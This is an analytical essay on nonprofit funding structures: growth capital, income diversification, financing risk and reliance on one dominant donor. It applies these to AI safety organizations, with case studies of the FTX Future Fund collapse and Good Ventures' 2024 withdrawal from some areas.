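Suppose 1,000 nonprofits rely on one type of funding source and another 1,000 rely on several. In the first group, 20 grow past $50 million and 300 close after losing their funding. In the second, two grow that large and 100 close. A researcher who studied only the 22 large nonprofits would correctly find that 91 percent had concentrated their income. A director who followed their example would have a better chance of growing that large, but three times the chance of closing. And if 91 percent of all nonprofits had concentrated their income, the same figure among the large ones would mean that concentration made no difference to their chance of growing large.

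Growth can also concentrate a nonprofit's funding in one source. If a nonprofit that receives $1 million each from foundations, individuals and fees wins $27 million in government contracts, government supplies 90 percent of its income, even though it never decided to give up the other sources. The American Kidney Fund had less than $6 million a year until the mid-1990s and relied on a mix of sources. A change in federal law then stopped medical providers from subsidizing poor patients' dialysis directly, and the fund began collecting donations from companies for this purpose. By 2004 its revenue was nearly $70 million. Its chief financial officer attributes the growth to the switch to corporate donors, but the change in the law had created an unusual opportunity.

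Bridgespan's earlier research on youth and environmental groups bears more directly on the missing middle. It found "breakpoints" at which the number of nonprofits falls sharply from one revenue category to the next. Foundation grants are important to small groups in both fields. As youth groups grow to about $3 million in revenue, and environmental groups to about $10 million, they add other types of income. Larger groups then rely increasingly on government or individual donors. Groups may plausibly get stuck while they search for a source large enough to replace foundations. But the drops may only reflect the width of the categories, as the dip in Hsieh and Olken's data on firms did.

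### Whether several kinds of income are safer

Research on diversified income mostly examines its effect on nonprofits' financial health, not on their size. The case for diversifying is that a nonprofit that depends entirely on government contracts may close if it loses them. If half of its money comes from private grants, the same loss is serious but "not necessarily fatal", as Hager and Hung put it in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*.

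However, each type of income has its own risks and requires its own skills. A charity that has learned to manage state contracts may need different staff to run a campaign for small donations, and the campaign may lose money for the first two years. In a dissertation on how nonprofits fared around a recession, Choi found that some types of income were more stable than others and that the benefits of diversification depended on the services a nonprofit provides. Adding an unstable source of income to a stable one could therefore make a charity less secure.

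How concentrated a nonprofit's funding looks also depends on what counts as a separate source. Youth Villages, which helps troubled children, got more than 90 percent of its money from state governments, but its funding looks fairly diversified if each department that paid it counts separately, because the money came from several departments in several states. Foster and Fine recommend this combination of one type of funder and many payers. A nonprofit then has to learn only one way of raising money and can survive losing any one payer, though a cut across all of them at once would still hurt it.

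### What large and flexible grants have achieved

If nonprofits stall for lack of growth capital, those that receive it should grow and then continue operating without more of it. In *The Equity Capital Gap*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Miller argues that a growth grant should be large, last for years and have no designated purpose, so that the nonprofit can use it to cover deficits, hire fundraisers or correct mistakes. She thought such a grant would typically have to be tens of millions of dollars. The average grant from the 100 largest American foundations was about $50,000, and even a rare grant of $2 million or $3 million would cover only a fraction of what a typical midsize nonprofit needed.

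She proposed that several funders pool their money and agree on how to measure success. Pooling also saves a nonprofit from writing a different report for each donor. The Edna McConnell Clark Foundation was an early supporter of this approach. It called its grants investments, looked for measurable social benefits and saw the need to bring in other funders who wanted the same results.

Funders choose organizations that already look promising, so a nonprofit's later growth may have little to do with their money. Youth Villages grew by more than 20 percent a year after 1990, largely by winning state contracts. A growth fund that had backed it in 2007 could easily have taken credit for growth that was already under way.

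The charter school network KIPP shows what growth capital is supposed to do. It had two middle schools when Don and Doris Fisher, the founders of the clothing company Gap, committed $15 million to help it expand across the country. The Fishers paid to build the organization, and according to Bradach and Kim, it no longer relies mainly on philanthropy to fund its yearly work. But Bradach and Kim picked KIPP because it succeeded, and charter schools have a natural next funder in the government, which pays them for each pupil.

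MacKenzie Scott's gifts are the largest recent experiment with flexible money. Between 2019 and May 2024 she gave $17.3 billion to more than 2,300 nonprofits, an average of about $7.5 million each. Bridgespan checked whether her gifts explained the rise of philanthropy among 297 large nonprofits. Scott had given to 38 of them, including 10 of the 33 that relied mainly on philanthropy, but Bridgespan could not identify any whose main source of income had changed as a result.

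We can't tell from this whether her gifts helped midsize groups grow. Every organization in Bridgespan's study had at least $50 million in annual revenue, so an average gift would have been at most 15 percent of that. The same gift to a group that spends $1 million a year would cover its whole budget for more than seven years. The group could hire a finance manager, build a reserve and try several new ideas, or it could triple its staff and face a crisis when the money ran out. To learn whether such gifts help groups of that size grow, researchers would need to follow recipients until they had spent the money and compare them with similar groups that received no gift. Asking recipients whether the money helped is less informative, because few will complain about a large gift with no conditions.

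### Grant terms in AI safety

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the biggest AI safety funder, already makes some grants of the kind Gregory and Howard recommend. Apollo received general support, Timaeus received money for its operating expenses, and Epoch AI and BlueDot Impact have had multi-year commitments. A group with $2.4 million over three years for general support can hire an operations manager, pay for software and keep a reserve without asking permission. Overhead rules hardly matter to it, because its grant isn't for a particular project.

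These examples involve groups that a large funder had already decided to back, so they may not be typical. A fair picture would require knowing, for every grant, whether the recipient can spend it freely, how long it lasts, whether the funder pays in advance, and how much overhead it allows. Grant terms may be worse for nonprofits that rely on several smaller project grants.

Matching pledges like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's can create a milder version of the theatre's problem. The recipient has to spend time and unrestricted money on fundraising before it can collect the full amount. The campaign is worthwhile if it brings in donors who will give again, but a team of five may have to take a researcher off research to run it.

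Companies have less trouble with this because they can choose to spend their shareholders' money on managers or software. If an AI safety company stalls, the cause is more likely to be a lack of investors or customers than a restriction on how it can use its money.

### Whether research groups need growth capital

Most of a research group's costs are salaries that recur every year. Suppose a team of five that spends $800,000 a year wants to grow to ten people and spend $1.7 million. Recruitment, equipment and a deposit on a larger office might be a one-time cost of $100,000, but the group would also need an additional $900,000 every year. A one-time growth grant of $1 million would let it hire the new researchers, but a year later it would need another $900,000 to keep them.

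Overholser's definitions also imply that a mid-stage research group is more likely to be short of dependable yearly income than of growth capital. He counts most grants for new programmes as ordinary income, because a healthy nonprofit always needs to develop new ideas, and that is most of what a research group does. A research group may never have customers who take over the cost, so it will reach take-off only if philanthropies or governments renew its grants reliably. It does need a reserve and someone to manage its finances, but a large enough ordinary unrestricted grant can cover both.

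Some nonprofits may do best by staying small. Miller points out that growth and financial stability often conflict, and that a group can sometimes reach more people through partners than by expanding. Three theorists who publish a useful method can also influence hundreds of researchers without hiring them.

Foster and Fine's results suggest that research groups may need government funding at much larger sizes. Of the six medical research institutes on their list, three relied mainly on government money and one on a foundation, while the main source for the other two is unknown. Advocacy groups may find it even harder to grow that large, since fewer than 5 percent of the 144 nonprofits on the list described advocacy as their central activity. For now, AI safety groups are still fairly far from the limit of what philanthropy can fund. Coefficient could have used what it gave in 2025 to pay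 the full costs of about eight organizations that spend $50 million each, or of more than 400 mid-stage groups that spend $1 million each.

Training programmes and evaluation nonprofits are more like the tutoring charity. A programme opening in a second city has to rent space and hire staff before its first students arrive. An evaluation group may spend $1.5 million turning its researchers' code into a system that others can run. Growth capital suits these one-time costs because they make later work cheaper.

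But the group still needs someone to pay for the work afterwards. If the evaluation group charges $100,000 per test, spends $60,000 of that on the test itself and has $600,000 a year in other costs, it must sell 15 tests a year to break even. If only six developers buy one test each per year, it loses $360,000 a year however well the system works. Its donors may decide that public safety is worth that much, but then they should plan to pay it every year. If they treat each payment as growth capital, they may keep rescuing the group while they wait for customers who don't exist.

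## Waiting for the next funder: financing risk and reliance on one donor

A group that needs money every year depends on future donors as well as current ones. A foundation that likes a new research team might still refuse it a first grant, because the grant would be largely wasted if nobody paid for the next stage. If every funder reasons this way, a sound project can go unfunded even though nobody has judged it bad.

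### How doubt about later money can stop a project

In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) define financing risk as the risk that later investors will refuse to fund a firm even though its value, if fully funded, has not changed. In their model, a young firm has no income and needs a fixed sum to get through each period. It may then fail, find a buyer, or learn nothing conclusive and need the same sum again. There are enough investors to fund every worthwhile firm, so a general shortage of money can't explain a refusal. But each investor can pay for only one period and has to predict whether others will fund the next one. Investors base this prediction on a public signal, such as a change of mood about an industry, which may have nothing to do with the firm.

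A simplified version has two stages. The first costs A and the second costs B. Let q be the chance that later funders pay B, and V the expected value of the project once they do. The first stage is worth funding only if

q(V − B) > A

Later funders want something worth B in return for their money, which leaves V − B for earlier funders. If A is $1 million, B is $4 million and V is $8 million, $4 million remains, and q must be above 0.25. A funder who estimates q at 0.6 expects $2.4 million in return for $1 million, while one who estimates it at 0.2 expects only $800,000 and refuses, even if both think equally well of the project.

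It is harder to explain why such doubts would last. The second stage costs $4 million and is worth $8 million, so later funders ought to pay for it, and the first funder ought to realize this. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare the problem to a series of coin flips, each a good bet by itself. An investor should pay for today's flip even if nobody will pay for tomorrow's. Investors can therefore all keep refusing only if doubt about later money makes the project worth less today. In their model it does, because a firm that may soon run out of cash has to accept a lower price from a buyer. They add that nervous employees might look for other jobs and customers might delay their orders.

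Suppose a team's two best researchers leave because of doubts about funding, and V falls from $8 million to $3 million. Later funders then refuse to pay $4 million, so the researchers were right to leave. If everyone had expected the money to arrive, the researchers would have stayed, and later funders would have been right to pay. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling for the same team with the same idea.

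Financing risk matters for projects that are neither very strong nor very weak. If a very strong project's V fell only to $6 million when the researchers left, later funders would still pay, so nobody would have reason to doubt them. Very weak projects, worth less than $4 million even with a full team, get nothing even when everyone is confident in later funders.

A first funder rich enough to pay for the second stage still has to commit to it in advance, so that the researchers stay. Once they have gone, it too would rather keep $4 million than spend it on something worth $3 million. The exception is an investor who never needs other funders. If a firm needs $5 million a year and the investor earns 10 percent, the investor would have to set aside $50 million for that firm alone.

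### Why funders don't pay for everything at once

The first funder could pay the whole $5 million at the start, but it would then lose the chance to stop if the first stage went badly. To see what this costs, split q into the chance that the idea passes its first stage and the chance that later money is available if it does. The table gives the expected gain from two ideas, assuming that a team with $5 million in the bank will spend it all even after its idea has failed:

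| Millions of dollars | Risky idea (50% chance of passing) | Safer idea (90% chance of passing) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in stages, later money certain | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Pay in stages, 60% chance of later money | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pay in stages, 20% chance of later money | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Pay for both stages at the start | −1.0 | 2.2 |

If later money is certain, the funder does best to fund both the safer and the risky idea in stages. If the chance of later money falls to 20 percent, the funder should fund the safer idea in full upfront and reject the risky one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore predict that in hard times fewer young firms will get money, but those that do will get more of it relative to their yearly spending. They cite anecdotes from 2009 of investors who would back a firm only if it took enough money to last several years.

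They illustrate the difference with two power plants. A coal plant uses established technology, so investors can commit all the money before construction begins. A plant that makes a new biofuel needs a pilot and then a demonstration before anyone should build it at full size, so its founders have to return to investors at each step, and those investors may no longer be willing to fund it. In AI safety, a second branch of a proven training course is more like the coal plant, and a new way to detect deception in AI models is more like the biofuel plant.

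Venture capitalists can partly reduce this risk by agreeing to pay a second sum if the firm reaches a milestone, whatever has happened to the market by then. But these agreements rarely cover more than one later payment, and the more novel a project is, the harder it is to say in advance what would count as success.

### Hot and cold periods in venture capital

Venture capital has boomed repeatedly, including in electronics in the 1960s, personal computers and biotechnology in the 1980s, the Internet in the late 1990s and clean energy from 2004 to 2006. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021), in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, note that investment sometimes increases sharply for reasons unrelated to the quality of the start-ups. In 1979, for example, the American government clarified an investment rule, allowing pension funds to put a little of their money into venture capital.

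Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, compared start-ups that began in hot and cold periods. They followed 12,285 American firms that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004, and checked what had become of them by the end of 2010. A quarter counted as active if investors backed more new firms than in the median quarter of the same era:

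| | First funded in an active quarter | First funded in a less active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed within three years of first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only firms that went public. Among these, the firms funded in active quarters had larger successes. If investors had merely become careless in those quarters, one would expect more failures and smaller successes. Multiplying the share of firms that went public by their average value gives about $38 million for each firm funded in an active quarter and $26 million for each of the others. This ignores acquisitions and the larger sums that investors put into firms funded in active quarters.

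The Internet bubble explains only part of the difference. When the researchers left out firms funded from 1998 to 2000, the link between active quarters and failure shrank by more than half but did not disappear, and the link with higher valuations when firms went public hardly changed. They also found that the same investors made riskier choices in hot periods than at other times. However, investors who had made fewer than five investments in the previous two years showed no reliable sign of larger successes to make up for the additional failures.

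Hot periods might be times when inventors have riskier ideas. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at changes in venture funding that followed fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and universities often set one budget for both kinds of fund, so when buyout funds raise more, venture capitalists can get more money too, even if start-ups have no better ideas than before. The effects were larger when measured this way, which suggests that plentiful money itself led investors to take more risks. But the result doesn't prove that they did so because they worried less about the next round, since they may have become more tolerant of risk for other reasons. The data also don't include the good firms that nobody funded in cold periods.

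A wave of closures after a boom is weak evidence that financing risk caused it. According to Janeway and colleagues, economists have found that many firms entered and then many left the markets for 46 products, from cars to penicillin, that were introduced well before a formal venture capital industry existed. Firms try different designs, customers settle on one, and most of the other firms close. If many AI safety companies closed in 2028, it might only mean that customers had worked out which tests they wanted.

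Companies such as Apollo, Goodfire and Irregular have raised money while investors were enthusiastic about AI. If that enthusiasm fades, a safety company could fail to raise its next round even if its product is as good as before. Companies still testing a new method would be the most exposed, while those with paying customers could cut their costs and wait. In an October 2008 email, Douglas Leone of the venture firm Sequoia gave the traditional warning that any company without at least a year's cash was in trouble.

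### What changes when one donor dominates

The same rule applies to nonprofits, but V is the good that the project does, because the first funder gets no shares. The funder should still subtract B, since the next donor's money could have done good elsewhere. A funder that ignored B would start too many projects and leave other donors to rescue them.

A dominant funder that likes a project removes much of the uncertainty about q. Coefficient Giving can make the first grant and every later one, so it comes close to being an investor that never needs outside money, and it doesn't have to guess what other funders will do. If a project's staff believe it will renew their grant, they have less reason to leave.

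When a field relies on one donor, a single refusal can be nearly final. Suppose five funders of similar size assess a good group independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of saying yes. The chance that at least one says yes is 83 percent. It falls to 30 percent if all five rely on the same adviser, or if only one is large enough to fund the group. A group that loses its main funder must also replace most of its budget at once, which may be more than all its other donors together can afford.

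### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund gave away money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022 amid allegations of fraud. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, citing The New York Times, reports that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. Anthropic, an AI developer, received $500 million of this. The other organizations shared more than $30 million, or roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each on average, which is close to what mid-stage organizations need.

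A signed commitment, or even cash in the bank, gave some of the fund's grantees little protection. Some never received money that the fund had committed. Others had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors and depositors, according to Open Philanthropy's *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events*.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the obvious next funder. It invited affected grantees in its areas to apply, but warned in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by* that it would hold them to its usual standard and could not guarantee funding. It explained in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that if FTX's money stopped, this standard would rise, because it would have more projects to choose from and would have to fund a smaller percentage of them, perhaps with smaller grants. A group could therefore lose its funding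 because of FTX's collapse even if it had never received money from FTX.

Some people received money to help them find other work. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for the career transitions of individual Future Fund grantees. This figure excludes its grants to organizations, so it doesn't show how much of the lost money Open Philanthropy replaced.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas

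In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund Coefficient, announced that it would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking. It said that its leaders lacked the capacity to engage with so many causes, and that the decision was "not reflective of the value" of the grantees' work. This fits the definition of financing risk almost exactly, because the money stopped for reasons unrelated to how well the projects were going.

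Neither foundation published a list of the areas, but Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures* gives the moral status of digital minds as an example of a subject its staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. The update calls such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk."

Most of the documented effects were on animal welfare groups, several of which replied to a forum post titled *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*:

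| Grantee | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shrimp Welfare Project | Open Philanthropy had supplied 80 to 90 percent of its funding; the Navigation Fund agreed to fill the gap until the end of 2026 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | The Navigation Fund filled its gap through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, a research group | The Navigation Fund sustained its work on insects through 2026; its other work on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding, and its work on digital sentience had some new money but no long-term commitment |
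| Arthropoda Foundation, which supports insect research | Had replaced only part of the money |

These are the groups' own accounts, and groups that need money have a reason to reply. Even so, the table shows few replacement funders. The same foundation rescued three of the four groups for a limited time, so those three went from relying on one donor to relying on another.

In AI safety, the best-documented case is Lightcone, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote in the discussion of the update that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong. It turned down Lightspeed Grants, which he had designed to help more donors give money away, and he largely stopped working on the project, partly for that reason. Another commenter thought Jaan Tallinn was the natural person to pay for these services because he was already using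 them. Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more donors and regretted the lost time. He said that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening," and that he became fixated on the problem again after FTX collapsed.

In October 2025, about 16 months after the announcement, Good Ventures partly reversed its decision. It became open to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy, though it would consider the policy work case by case. A team with six months of savings would have broken up long before then.

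But organizations could sometimes survive when the largest funder refused to support them. Eleos AI, Rob Long's group on AI consciousness, opened a few months after Good Ventures ruled out funding work on the subject, but Macroscopic, Longview and others funded it. The field needed little enough money for these funders to cover, but they would have found it much harder to replace Coefficient across all of AI safety.

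Neither shock resulted from the grantees' performance, so researchers could learn a good deal from both. They could compare how many Future Fund grantees and how many similar groups with other funders were still operating three years later. If most of the affected groups survived, depending on one donor would be less dangerous than it looks.

### Whether new donors have reduced the risk

By Manifund's figures, Coefficient supplied 72 percent of AI safety funding in 2025. If every funder gave what Manifund expects for 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to about 54 percent. Most of that fall would come from the expected giving of the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, and Astralis, which has published no figure for that year. Without those two, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 67 percent. Longview and Macroscopic would contribute little to the fall, because their combined share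 would stay at 16 percent.

Some of these forecasts are unreliable. Estimates of Longview's giving in 2026 have ranged from $200 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation had published none of its AI safety grants by November. A director therefore can't count on money from either funder when planning next year's payroll.

More donors don't necessarily mean more independent decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes how it began to support other funders on a large scale, and Coefficient Giving now advises dozens of AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give. This protects a grantee against another change of mind at Good Ventures, because Coefficient Giving's staff can offer a project they like to another funder. But it doesn't help if the staff are unconvinced, and they may be turning the grantee down on behalf of several donors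 at once.

Donors who made their money at AI companies bring a different risk. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, and many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic hold much of theirs in company shares. If the value of AI companies fell sharply, these donors would have less to give in the same year, just as safety companies were finding it harder to attract investors. Ten donors who own the same shares are safer than one, since they won't all change their strategy together, but they offer much less protection against a crash than ten donors with unrelated wealth would. Some groups that test OpenAI's models may also prefer not to take its foundation's money.

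### Caps on a funder's share

A large funder could force groups to find other donors by refusing to supply more than half of any group's budget, but this works only if those donors exist. In 2025 all the funders other than Coefficient gave about $156 million. Even if they had distributed all of it ideally among Coefficient's grantees, a 50 percent cap would have limited Coefficient to the same amount, less than half of what it gave that year. Forecasts for 2026 put the other funders' giving at about $850 million, in which case the same cap would block much less of Coefficient's giving.

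A cap also brings back the financing risk that a dominant funder had removed, because that funder's approval is no longer enough and a group must find other donors too. New groups would suffer most, as they have had little time to meet other donors. Applying the cap only to large, established groups and phasing it in over several years would be more sensible.

### Matching offers

Matching works best when several donors like a project but each fears being the only funder. If one promises $400,000 on condition that the others together give the same amount by June, none of them risks paying for half a project. Donors who would all have refused can then fund the work without changing their opinion of it.

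A conditional offer does not help a group that other donors have examined and rejected, or whose work only one funder understands, because the group receives neither the offered money nor the other donors' share. A funder should therefore find out why other donors are holding back before it makes an offer conditional. If the funder would pay the full amount anyway, the condition misleads other donors about what their gifts achieve.

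### Multi-year commitments

A three-year commitment makes it easier for a group to hire and plan, but the funder cannot stop paying if the work fails early. Suppose a team spends $800,000 a year, and there is a 30 percent chance that its approach will have clearly failed by the end of the first year. If the team would keep spending anyway, the expected waste is 30 percent of the remaining $1.6 million, or $480,000. For a group with a long record, the chance of failure might be 5 percent and the expected waste $80,000, which is a reasonable amount to pay for stability.

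Funders who make such promises may also choose grantees more cautiously. In a separate paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who tolerate early failure back less radical projects, because tolerance is expensive when failure is likely. An AI safety funder that gave every grantee three years of funding might reject the most unusual ideas, including some it would have funded for one year.

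A narrower promise would avoid much of this drawback. The funder could keep the right to stop funding if the work fails, but give up the right to stop because its own strategy or budget has changed. Good Ventures said its exits were not a judgement on the grantees, so a funder can sometimes tell these reasons apart. The promise is easier to write for a training programme, which can agree on a number of graduates, than for a theorist. No such promise protects a grantee if the funder goes bankrupt.

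### Exit grants

An exit grant is a final payment that gives a group time to find another funder. It leaves the original funder free to stop and costs a known amount. The areas that Good Ventures left made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking, so funding them all for another year would have cost less than 5 percent of one year's giving.

The Shrimp Welfare Project had something similar, because its existing grant ran until the end of 2025, about 18 months after the announcement. It used that time to replace a donor that had supplied most of its budget, whereas Future Fund grantees had no warning.

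Early notice may matter as much as money. A group that learns in January that its grant will end in December can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wait five months for the result and still have time to try elsewhere, which it couldn't do if it learned in November. If the funder is ending the grant for reasons other than the quality of the work, it should also say so publicly. If the group finds no other funder, the exit grant at least lets it finish and publish its research and gives its staff time to find other jobs.
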